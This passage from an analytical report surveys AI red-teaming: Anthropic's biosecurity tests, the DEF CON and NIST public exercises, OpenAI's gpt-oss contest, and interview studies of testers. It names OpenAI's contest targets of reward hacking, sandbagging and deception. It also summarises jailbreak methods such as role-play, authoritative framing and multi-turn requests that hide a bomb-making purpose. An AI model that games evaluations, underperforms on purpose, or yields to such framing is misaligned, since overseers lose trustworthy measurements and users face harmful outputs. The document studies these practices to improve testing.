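Even so, the findings quickly entered politics. The day before the post appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making biological weapons required knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) quotes him as saying that "today's AI tools can fill in some of these steps", but he added that AI could not yet help build a weapon. That November, Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that people were repeatedly citing the danger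 as a reason for caution about open-source AI. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which gives outsiders a good reason to want the evidence, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

A contractor later supplied some of the missing detail. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, the executive chair of Gryphon Scientific wrote that Anthropic had approached his firm to red-team its models. Anthropic's post does not name Gryphon, but the subject and dates fit. Gryphon's staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. They also tested versions that imitated older models, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and found that these versions did significantly worse. Casagrande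 acknowledged that the main shortcoming was that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to show how much the models would help an attacker.

| | Crowdworkers, 2021–22 | Biosecurity experts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find, measure and reduce harmful replies | Set a baseline for risk and develop a repeatable method |
| Threat model | Open-ended: a user who wants harmful replies | A bad actor who wants help with biological weapons |
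| Testers' expertise | Unknown | High, but Anthropic gave no names or numbers |
| Time | At least two tasks an hour, with five conversations per task | More than 150 hours over six months |
| Access | Chat with one of twelve research models | Secure connection without the public version's monitoring and enforcement |
| Findings published | 38,961 attacks with ratings and scores | General conclusions |
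| Fixes reported | Safeguards compared, with some harmful replies remaining | Training changes and filters, with no measured effect |

### What secrecy protects

Anthropic had good reason to withhold some of this. A list of questions that drew accurate answers about biological weapons would guide an attacker's study, and knowing where the model was most reliable would save the attacker time. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that some teams withhold even their instructions to testers to guard against misuse.

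The crowdworkers' data carried risks too. Ganguli and colleagues warned that someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model, as an independent researcher had recently done with posts from 4chan. They consulted academics and people at three companies, decided that publishing the data would do more good than harm, and said they would have preferred to discuss the question in a neutral forum. They also admitted worrying that people might publicise the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press. Nobody outside the company can tell how much a similar concern influenced the decision about the biological findings.

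Most of the missing facts about the experts would be useless to an attacker. Suppose Anthropic had written that five virologists spent thirty hours each on forty questions, at a cost of $200,000. That would help a regulator judge how much weight the conclusions deserved without teaching a terrorist anything. Casagrande published several facts of this kind within five months. Anthropic could also have reported the share of dangerous answers before and after its repairs without printing a single question. Describing the scope takes more care, since publishing a list of untested pathogens would be unwise, but broad categories would be safe enough. Where details must stay secret, an outside body could confirm that the developer's summary is accurate.

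*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that reporting on such tests may itself draw attention to how people could misuse AI. That is a reason to think carefully before announcing a biological exercise at all. But once a chief executive has described the findings to the Senate, disclosing the number of hours spent on the exercise adds very little to the danger.

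### The promised disclosure process

In the 2023 post, Anthropic also said it was piloting a process for developers and others to report risks and fixes to one another. Feffer and colleagues found it still under development in 2024. Anthropic's undated page *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot with other AI laboratories, compares it to how security researchers report software flaws, and says best practice is not yet clear. It gives no examples of risks the laboratories have reported. Under "Information Sharing on Risks", Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* now points to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped found. The pilot may have grown into the forum's work, but this is hard to tell from outside. Even if such a process succeeded, it would mainly inform developers and governments rather than buyers.

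Anthropic's own reporting has improved more visibly. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, describes a small study of the kind missing in 2023. Novices with access to a model did somewhat better on a weapons-planning task than novices without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic also reported mixed conclusions from its expert red-teamers. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to test for biological and other catastrophic risks and publish what they find.

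Testers' access also needs to be reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and attack its models. About 50,000 people had access, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have gained it by taking a red-teaming job. Its review found no clearly concerning misuse.

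Anthropic blacked out a separate incident in the same report. It had asked one of its own models to review the draft, and it printed the model's criticism that the report could have included a less detailed version of the incident. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair but left the incident blacked out in the published report.

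## Public red-teaming events and what became of their findings

At public events, outsiders do the attacking and hundreds of people see part of what happens, which seems to make them less secretive than exercises like Anthropic's biosecurity tests. But somebody still has to analyse and release the results. The organisers of the best-known event took almost eight months to publish their analysis, and the US government never published its report on another.

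### DEF CON, August 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge ran for two and a half days at DEF CON in Las Vegas. Its organisers were AI Village, which runs AI events at the conference, and two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The White House was a sponsor. Visitors attacked eight language models, supplied by Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to the organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. In their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers report that about 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened and that 2,244 took part, including 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states.

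*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes to work on 21 tasks. They could clearly attempt several, because the winner submitted 24 conversations and had 21 accepted, although the Carnegie Mellon review describes the event as one task per visitor. The organisers linked each task to a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as privacy or protection from algorithmic discrimination.

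Visitors were free to pick their tasks, and they had strong preferences. These were the three most popular and the three least popular:

| Task | What the visitor had to get the model to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Reveal a hidden card number | 2,350 |
| Bad math | Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 |
| Network security | Make the visitor an administrator of a fictional company's network | 1,378 |
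| Multilingual inconsistencies | Do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English | 414 |
| Citizen rights misinformation | Give false information about the rights of US citizens | 275 |
| Overcorrection | Treat similar questions about a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 |

The three most popular tasks account for 31% of the conversations and the three least popular for 5%. The popular tasks are puzzles in which success is obvious, such as getting the model to output the card number. To demonstrate overcorrection, a visitor had to ask the model similar questions about two groups and compare the answers, which is slower and less fun. The organisers had listed a wide range of harms, but the visitors' choices left some of them thinly tested.

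A visitor who thought an attack had worked submitted the conversation for grading. Some tasks had a fairly firm test, such as checking a false statement against Wikipedia. Others required judgement, for example on whether a model had been "apologetic" for human rights violations. The organisers' slides do not identify the graders or explain how they settled doubtful cases.

The visitors held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, and the graders accepted 2,702. The success rate therefore depends on the denominator:

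2,702 / 6,384 = 42% of submissions

2,702 / 17,469 = 15% of conversations

The slides give a third figure, 45.39% of submissions, without explaining it. It may be an average of the rates for the separate tasks. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but the organisers' own totals imply 7.8.

Press coverage mostly used success rates per submission. ITPro Today reported 76% for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information, although it mistook the 2,702 accepted submissions for the total. Visitors submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, so the 76% means that the graders usually agreed with them, not that the chatbots got three quarters of their sums wrong. The rates may differ partly because anyone can check a sum on a phone, while recognising an invented law takes some legal knowledge.

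### Eight months to a report

The organisers announced the main figures within the month. They published their analysis, called a transparency report, on 3 April 2024, the same day as Foreign Policy's article *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). President Biden had already signed the order that made red-teaming part of federal AI policy, so the report on the largest public test of the method came too late to inform the order.

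OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the main findings of the challenge's report. The most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked, and so did speaking with authority about a subject, which could lead a model to agree with something false. The report concluded that users might cause this by accident when they mention their own opinions in a question. When users wrote aggressively, the models did not push them toward more extreme views. Most replies were about as harmful as the messages they answered, and in a few cases the model calmed things down.

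These findings are useful, but they describe language models in general, because the dataset does not identify which company's model produced each conversation. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safety layers. A hospital could not use the dataset to judge which of two suppliers was safer, and an outsider could not use it to check whether a company had fixed a particular flaw. The companies may have learned more privately.

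The dataset is on Humane Intelligence's GitHub page, and the report's authors call it "semi-public". Some of those authors worked at Cohere and Google, which both supplied models, and the companies, government bodies and civil society groups behind the event saw the report before publication. The authors say they worked independently. Favouritism toward a particular supplier is unlikely because the labels are missing, but their absence also meant that no supplier faced an embarrassing comparison.

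Two months after the event, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues argued in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief for the New York research institute Data & Society, that this kind of red-teaming cannot assess harms that arise in social settings. Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to sort job applications, and it rates applicants from one part of town slightly lower. Each rating might look reasonable by itself. The harm would show up only across hundreds of applications, and only because the employer acts on the ratings. A visitor with 50 minutes and a chat window could not find this. The overcorrection task came closest to testing for this kind of harm, since it required comparing groups, but visitors chose it least.

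AI Village raised a more technical objection to its own event in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. The group wrote that single examples of bad behaviour can show testers where to look but are not a proper evaluation of a model. A chatbot that reveals a card number once might do so in one request out of ten or one out of a million.

The group therefore changed the format for August 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that its public documentation was wrong or incomplete. A panel of the institute's own safety staff ruled on each report and paid cash for those that justified a change to the documentation. The organisers had promised that independent experts would mediate disputes. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes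 the event as less flashy and more procedural than the one in 2023. The new format clearly helps buyers, who can read the corrected documentation of a named model. An account of the lessons appeared by October.

### The 2024 US exercise

A second series of public events began that autumn, this time with the US government as a partner. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe an online qualifying round followed by a smaller in-person event. They argue that red teams inside companies are often too uniform and rely on the developer's own categories of harm, and that the standard lists of AI risks are too general to guide a test of a particular product.

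Humane Intelligence ran the qualifier with NIST in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three invented situations, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

The topics were deliberately trivial. In its instructions to red-teamers, NIST (2025) said that the spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, the meals for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and the travel advice for false statements made with confidence. It suggested trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Participants could also succeed by making a model withhold something harmless, so a model that refused to discuss television at all would have failed the test. Using these substitutes lets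 testers and organisers discuss every detail openly. However, developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, so how easily a model reveals the end of a drama may not predict how it handles a request about weapons.

Open enrolment brought in many kinds of people. Kennedy and colleagues write that such exercises draw on the diversity of an entire country. The entry rules allowed for that, but the participants may not have been so diverse, because they had to hear about the event and want to take part.

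The 30 highest scorers went on to Arlington, Virginia, for a red-teaming event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security, on 24–26 October. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The targets were office software with generative AI built in, including a tool that made video from text and one that answered questions from a set of documents. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, a participant recalled meeting engineers from Microsoft and Meta and officials from several federal bodies.

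Two teams of participants tried to produce harmful outputs in six risk categories from NIST AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI and what organisations can do about them. They also judged whether the guide was useful for red-teaming. This second task was unusual, and it was a sensible way to address the complaint that such lists of risks are too general.

Kennedy and colleagues describe the results as scientifically significant, but their paper is only a short abstract for a conference talk. They do not report how many attacks succeeded, give a verdict on the NIST guide, or name the government partner in Arlington.

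### The report that the government did not publish

The testers finished a report. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the same participant wrote that it documented the vulnerabilities they found and the attacks they used, and that it "was never published". The participant notes that this was January 2025, the month Trump took office, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises an August 2025 Wired investigation. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the report stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Department of Commerce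 declined to comment.

There is strong evidence that the report existed and that the government did not publish it, since a participant and Wired's sources both say so. The evidence about the motive is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources, but their explanation is plausible. According to The Decoder, the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 ordered NIST to revise its risk framework and remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion". A report that tested companies' products against NIST's guidance might well have been unwelcome. The plan also called for the kind of red-teaming that the participants had done in Arlington.

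After the change of government, NIST did still publish a report on the wider pilot that included the qualifier. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025) describes tests of seven applications from five organisations. In September 2026, NIST followed it with a manual for planning similar evaluations. The pilot report was probably easier to release because it concentrates on method and identifies its example applications only as A, B and C.

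The pilot report also shows how uncertain the judging was. Annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules in 508 conversations from red-teaming and other tests. In the first set of judgements, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In a set that NIST calls calibrated, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Violations made up 29% of the yes-or-no answers in the first set and 18% in the calibrated one. NIST deserves credit for publishing both sets, since most developers would have reported a single percentage.

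Some of what the Arlington teams wrote could have helped attackers, so a delay while the four companies made repairs would have been reasonable. But the teams had also assessed a public document that NIST was encouraging companies to use. If the teams found that parts of it didn't work, publishing that finding would have endangered nobody, and companies planning their own tests needed to know.

Government testers later faced a more direct restriction. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented a new executive order. The center continued to test models internally. This account also relies on unnamed sources. The reported reason was national security rather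 than a change of government, but the effect on buyers and researchers was much the same because the assessments were no longer published.

### OpenAI's prize for new flaws

In August 2025, OpenAI offered prizes totalling $500,000 for finding flaws in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models it had just released, which anyone can download and run. Entrants competed through Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Weedon (2025), who has worked on safety and security at several technology companies, welcomed the contest but questioned its rules in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*.

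The stakes were higher than with a chatbot that OpenAI runs itself, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, or force them to keep its safeguards. A flaw found after release may stay in every copy, and much of the benefit of finding it lies in improving later models and helping people who build their own protections. OpenAI told entrants that every new issue could become a reusable test.

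The company asked for flaws in how the models pursue goals and respond to tests, more than for offensive text. Its list included reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, and sandbagging, in which it performs below its ability when evaluated. Entrants could also look for deception, tool misuse, data leaks, and ways to manipulate the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Weedon approved of the move beyond content moderation but worried that a focus on dramatic future threats would draw attention from existing harms, such as misinformation or unhealthy attachments to chatbots.

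Her most practical objection was that entrants could not tell what counted as "novel". OpenAI wanted vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before, but it was unclear which ones it already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. Entrants could read the published research and the models' documentation, but they could not check a discovery against what OpenAI's staff had found. Somebody who noticed a serious flaw might reasonably assume OpenAI already knew about it and spend the week on something more obscure.

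The DEF CON organisers had handled this better two years earlier. They gave contestants a handout of known prompt injections, messages that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In one task, contestants had to get a harmful reply using a known trick. In another, they had to get one without using anything on the handout. Contestants knew what counted as new, and the organisers could see whether old tricks still worked.

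There is a case for OpenAI's rule, since paying repeatedly for the same discovery would waste prize money, and publishing a list of unrepaired flaws in a model that anyone can download would help attackers. But the company could have named broad types of known flaw without explaining how to exploit them. It would also have helped to offer a smaller prize for showing that a known problem was worse or more common than people thought, because users are more likely to run into a common old flaw than a rare new one.

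Weedon wrote as the contest began, so she criticized its design rather than what entrants found or what OpenAI did with their findings. She asked for a report, building on the existing model card, that would explain which risks OpenAI chose to address and why, and whether the findings changed anything. To answer those questions, OpenAI would need to go beyond listing the winning entries and say, for each confirmed flaw, whether it changed a later model or its advice to developers, or decided to do nothing.

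### What the public can contribute

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examine what public red-teaming events can offer participants. They interviewed 26 people and observed three events. The interviews and observations are good evidence of how those people understand red-teaming and how the events work, but they cannot show how often public testing makes a product safer.

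Singh and colleagues found that most public red-teaming experiments follow the same steps. Organisers gather some critical thinkers, give them access to a finished system, invite them to make it misbehave, and use the results to reduce the bad behaviour and test later models. The public becomes involved after the developer has decided what to build and whom to sell it to. Singh and colleagues call this a power asymmetry, and ask whether organisers are protecting the public or using it as a resource. The second description partly fits DEF CON, where the companies received free testing from more than 17,000 conversations and the organisers gave away three graphics cards as prizes.

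In their view, the events are good at teaching people how to live with generative AI and watch for its failures. Participants benefit from this even if no one publishes a report. A student who has got a chatbot to invent a mountain range will probably check its geography in future. But an event can teach 2,244 people a great deal and still reveal little about whether any of the eight models was fit to release.

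Kennedy and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that when a public body runs the exercise, civil society keeps some power over how companies develop and use AI, and small firms get testing they could not otherwise arrange. The Arlington event partly supports this view, because participants could criticise the government's guide as well as the products. But companies had volunteered the products, the risk categories came from NIST's guide, and participants had no power to publish what they wrote.

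Singh and colleagues want the public involved earlier and for longer. They recommend examining the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, as military and security red teams often do, because accidents in complex systems tend to arise from routine practices. They also propose a public discussion of what safety people can reasonably expect from AI, starting from the harms they encounter in everyday life, so that developers can address those harms early in design.

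NIST's pilot took a small step in this direction. Alongside the red-teamers, field testers used the same kinds of application for ordinary purposes, such as planning a meal around their own dietary needs, and then answered questions about the experience. But they followed a script that NIST had written and used applications that companies had already built.

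## What studies of red-teamers at work reveal

Developers' accounts of red-teaming exercises usually give more detail about the model than about the people who attacked it. Readers seldom learn who the testers were, whom they answered to, or what happened when they found something awkward. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the testers' instructions. Several researchers have therefore asked testers directly about their work.

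Research on red-teamers at work is recent. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski asked people in various jobs how and why they attacked language models. Formal red teams for these models barely existed at the time. Since then, two groups have interviewed people who red-team for an employer or a university, rather than at public events like those Data & Society observed.

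### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with red-teamers. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Five participants were red-teamers inside technology companies, three were engineers who did red-teaming alongside their main job, and five were university researchers. The others were two testers at outsourcing firms, a product manager, and an outside expert on risk and crisis management. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women.

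Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before public release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and a late launch, which gives senior staff a reason to prefer that testers find nothing serious.

One outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester's team attacked a weather prediction system. They got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. The team also invented entertaining reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought these might work well as social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

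These two testers may have been describing the same project. Both worked for outsourcing firms, talked about false weather or disaster information, and described a red team of six. Snowball sampling makes such overlap more likely. If they were colleagues, the study's two clearest examples of a boss wanting the red team to lose are one example reported by two people. That would make the story more believable but weaker evidence that such pressure is common.

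The testers often had little standing. One red team consisted of six junior staff facing a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another consisted of four part-time interns. The Carnegie Mellon reviewers had suspected that internal teams would hold back from recommending anything drastic, which seems plausible for interns.

Findings sometimes reached people who could act on them. One company tester described writing up his results and sending suggested improvements to the relevant departments. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for make-up and clothes said that early results fell short of the standards for Apple's App Store, and that colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The director could not overrule Apple's standards, which may have helped the engineer's team.

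Ren and colleagues did not check these accounts against test records or ask the managers for their side, so the interviews cannot show what share of findings led to repairs. They do suggest that published reports say so little about follow-up partly because, in some cases, there was no repair to describe. Legal caution or lack of space could also explain this.

### Keyword lists and experts

Some of the testers had little say in what they looked for. At a social media company, one participant checked a chatbot that wrote comments under people's posts. He and three colleagues each looked for a different part of a list of banned keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the list. The outside expert, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. His job was to write prompts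 that might get the chatbot to use one of the terms.

A woman who worked on AI for an e-commerce platform gave an explanation for minimal compliance that system cards are unlikely to include. Her company did not want to be the least compliant in the industry, because regulators might notice, but it would "aim to be the second least". She said the safest company would give its customers a worse product.

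China's controls on online speech probably explain much of what was on these lists, so the practice may not be typical of companies elsewhere. But a fixed list from any regulator could narrow the range of risks that red-teamers test for in the same way. A chatbot could avoid all five thousand terms and still give dangerous medical advice.

Bringing in experts did not always broaden the testing. At a company making a therapy chatbot, the psychologists who advised on training and testing knew therapy but not how generative AI worked. Their questionnaires worked well enough in a clinic, but users became confused or impatient when a chatbot asked the questions, and the company had to shorten them. On the government chatbot, the expert's manager told him to use his imagination and skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it, although retesting those attacks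 could have checked that assumption.

One of the university researchers added that testers can know the developers too well. If they know how their colleagues trained a model, they tend to look for flaws where the training suggests they might be, which is also where the defenders expect them.

A system card that mentions only "expert testers" omits the testers' fields, how well they understood the product, and whether they could choose their own attacks. A reader needs these details to judge their expertise.

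### Borrowed definitions of harm

Many researchers test models with adversarial datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to draw out harmful replies. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse these datasets. They identified 107 suitable people, ranked them by the downloads, citations and other attention their work had received, and invited 76. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Twelve of the 22 interviewees had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and one was in high school.

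The interviewers read participants' published work beforehand and asked about particular decisions in it. This makes it harder for people to describe an ideal procedure they never followed, though it doesn't remove the weaknesses of self-report.

Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red-teaming as a search problem. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the tester has to find the ones that break the model and test as wide a range as possible. The other two participants treated it more like sorting, in which the tester decides whether a reply belongs to a known category such as hate speech. Both approaches require someone to define harm first, and many participants used someone else's definition.

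Participants often chose datasets and classifiers for practical reasons. One used a dataset from earlier papers so his results would be comparable with theirs. Another took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 attacks. He mostly kept requests for illegal advice, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer requests for fake news about celebrities. A third used an existing classifier to score offensive replies, and so adopted its definition of toxicity.

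Reusing a dataset also brings in its faults. One participant found that BeaverTails, another popular collection, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but most were rewordings of the same few. Building a new dataset avoids this problem but still requires judgement. To build one about social stigmas, a team asked people for examples and read the research, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in their home country.

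Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single exchanges, in which the attacker sends one message and the model replies once. A participant who studied longer conversations explained that a model may refuse a direct question about building a bomb but give detailed instructions after several turns that hide the purpose. None of the 22 had worked with an expert from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming, although one of them said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional. Anthropic's biosecurity exercise did include people qualified to make the equivalent judgments in biology.

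Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the participants often did not address "risk for whom". This helps explain why many published results are narrow in scope. A paper may report a model's attack success rate to one decimal place even though a student chose which harms to count based on the need for a dataset that reviewers would recognise.

The study provides much less evidence about how companies work. Three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%). Company teams may have better definitions and more specialists, or they may use the same public datasets. Observing them would settle this, but companies keep much of their work confidential, which is one reason the researchers chose interviews. In academia, one participant's lab lost access to OpenAI's models after OpenAI flagged it for breaking the terms of use, because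 its research involved generating harmful content.

### The comparison with content moderation

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that AI companies are repeating the mistakes social media companies made with content moderation (reviewing what users post and removing what is harmful). All four work at Microsoft Research, and they state that their essay draws on no particular empirical study and no internal information from Microsoft.

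The studies first examine whose values decide what counts as harmful. Early social media companies left this to their own employees, and one rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down". The employees were not much like the users, and they often underestimated harms to women and minorities. AI companies have also started from their own staff's ideas of harm and adjusted them over time. Even a sincere team can miss harms that its members have never had to worry about.

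Social media companies moved much of their moderation to contractors, often overseas, and Gillespie and colleagues see red-teaming moving the same way. They say that outside experts sometimes receive model credits, job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money, and that employees may have signed non-disclosure agreements that stop them from raising concerns in public. If this is right, it helps explain why published reports leave out the testers' expertise. A company that hires testers through a contractor may not know much about them, and the testers cannot correct the record.

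The comparison with content moderation is weaker in some places. Anthropic published its crowdworkers' pay and released their attacks, so outsourced work does not have to be secret. Red-teaming may also be harder on workers than moderation, because they have to think like a harasser or a trafficker and produce the material themselves rather than look at what somebody else has posted. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause moral injury, meaning distress from acting against one's own moral code.

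The main empirical support comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. These workers included moderators and data labelers as well as red-teamers. Only nine of the people surveyed did any red-teaming, and four of those did no other content work. Seven of the interviewees did some red-teaming, and one did only red-teaming. To protect participants, the survey did not ask for employers' names, so readers cannot tell how many workplaces it covered.

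Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, cite those findings and press accounts as evidence that red-teamers can suffer guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. They also try to explain why people would feel bad about being cruel to a machine. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed signs of stress when they gave a virtual learner electric shocks for wrong answers, even though they knew she wasn't real. They showed some stress even when she communicated only by text. This makes the harm plausible, although stress during an experiment is very different from lasting illness.

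Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positively about their tasks, which is some evidence against the concern about testers' well-being. The concern also comes from a small circle of researchers, since Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three works. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for a research workshop, lists testers' well-being as a topic that still needs study.

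The Chinese interviews provide some independent support. An outsourced tester said his company left people to look after their own mental health. The woman from the e-commerce platform said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women because they thought the work was bad for the men's health. She was describing one workplace, but a published report would not normally mention such a policy.

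Gillespie and colleagues also object to the DEF CON organisers' claim that their event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists. They point out that people may avoid a therapist for many reasons, including stigma. That is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone at DEF CON needed one, and spending fifty minutes trying to get a chatbot to reveal a card number is very different from labelling violent images for months.

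### Failures outside the model

Majumdar and colleagues also argue, without new data, that companies test models and neglect the systems around them. Suppose a hospital's chatbot always recommends the right dose, but the program that copies its answer into the patient's record drops the decimal point. Red-teaming the chatbot would not reveal the error. Microsoft's red team has made a similar case for testing whole systems.

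They propose red-teaming at every stage of a system's life, from first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. Testers would ask different questions at each stage. During design, they would ask whether users might rely on the system too much, and during maintenance, whether anyone would notice it slowly getting worse. Retirement also carries risks, because staff may trust the replacement to do things that only the old system did.

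Many published reports are narrow in scope, probably because a system card describes a model, and the developer often cannot know what a hospital, for example, will connect it to. The hospital would have to test those connections itself.

Majumdar and colleagues probably understate how much testing of the system around the model already happens. The team that paused the weather sensors was attacking that system, and the engineer with the try-on app tested how the app handled a flood of user requests or a weak network. Work like this may be common inside companies but absent from reports about models.

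To address the missing follow-up, they also recommend that organisations record each problem, rank it by risk, repair it, and check that the repair has not caused a new one. Without this, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They do not expect organisations to fix everything, so leaving a flaw alone can be reasonable if someone has deliberately decided to do so.

The proposal would be expensive, and it would need cooperation from departments that may currently be hoping the red team fails. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it would require organisational changes, and that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI because a model can respond differently to the same request. A chatbot that refuses a request today may grant it tomorrow, so a fix is harder to confirm than on a patched server, where an engineer can usually check that the attack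 is now blocked.

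## How the testers' instructions change what an exercise finds

The four people in China who divided a list of banned keywords between them were unlikely to find anything not on the list. Most instructions give testers more freedom, so the effect of the instructions is harder to see. Feffer and colleagues tried to measure that effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Three of them also wrote the 2024 Carnegie Mellon review. The framing effect is a well-known finding in psychology that people often respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes. The researchers compared the instructions in 228 earlier works, then ran an experiment in which they changed the instructions and kept the attacker the same.

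### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Of the 228 works, 38 describe red-teaming by people and 190 describe automated methods. Feffer and colleagues left out attacks that reuse a fixed text or work directly on a model's internal numbers, because these involve no instructions to compare. Three of the researchers read overlapping batches of the works and merged their notes into thirteen dimensions. The team also had a ChatGPT research tool compare the instructions. They acknowledge that its answer may have influenced which dimensions they noticed, although they checked every entry against the original works.

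The thirteen dimensions fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Dimensions | Range in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The request | How narrowly it names the harm; length; examples; definitions of harm | One line to more than 500 words; any harmful behaviour to a single field such as medicine |
| The testers | Expertise; role; incentives; whether they work at the same time | The general public to licensed professionals; $38 for a short study to $2,000 for an expert |
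| The attack | Target and means of access; permitted actions; limits on time or attempts | Thirty minutes to two weeks |
| The results | How someone judges success; format of the findings | A yes-or-no mark to a numerical score; free-form notes to a fixed template |

Two exercises can test the same system for the same kind of harm under almost entirely different instructions. Organisers often give human testers a list of things not to do, such as deleting a client's data, while developers often tell a language model used as an attacker to ignore any limits, since it might otherwise refuse. People usually judge the replies after the attack, but in many automated methods the judge's score goes straight back to the attacking model and guides its next attempt.

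Only some of the 228 works print their instructions in full, and Feffer and colleagues do not count how many. They argue that everyone should disclose instructions, and a count would have shown how far current practice falls short of that. Even published instructions can be incomplete, since organisers of a live event may have answered testers' questions on the day.

### The experiment, step by step

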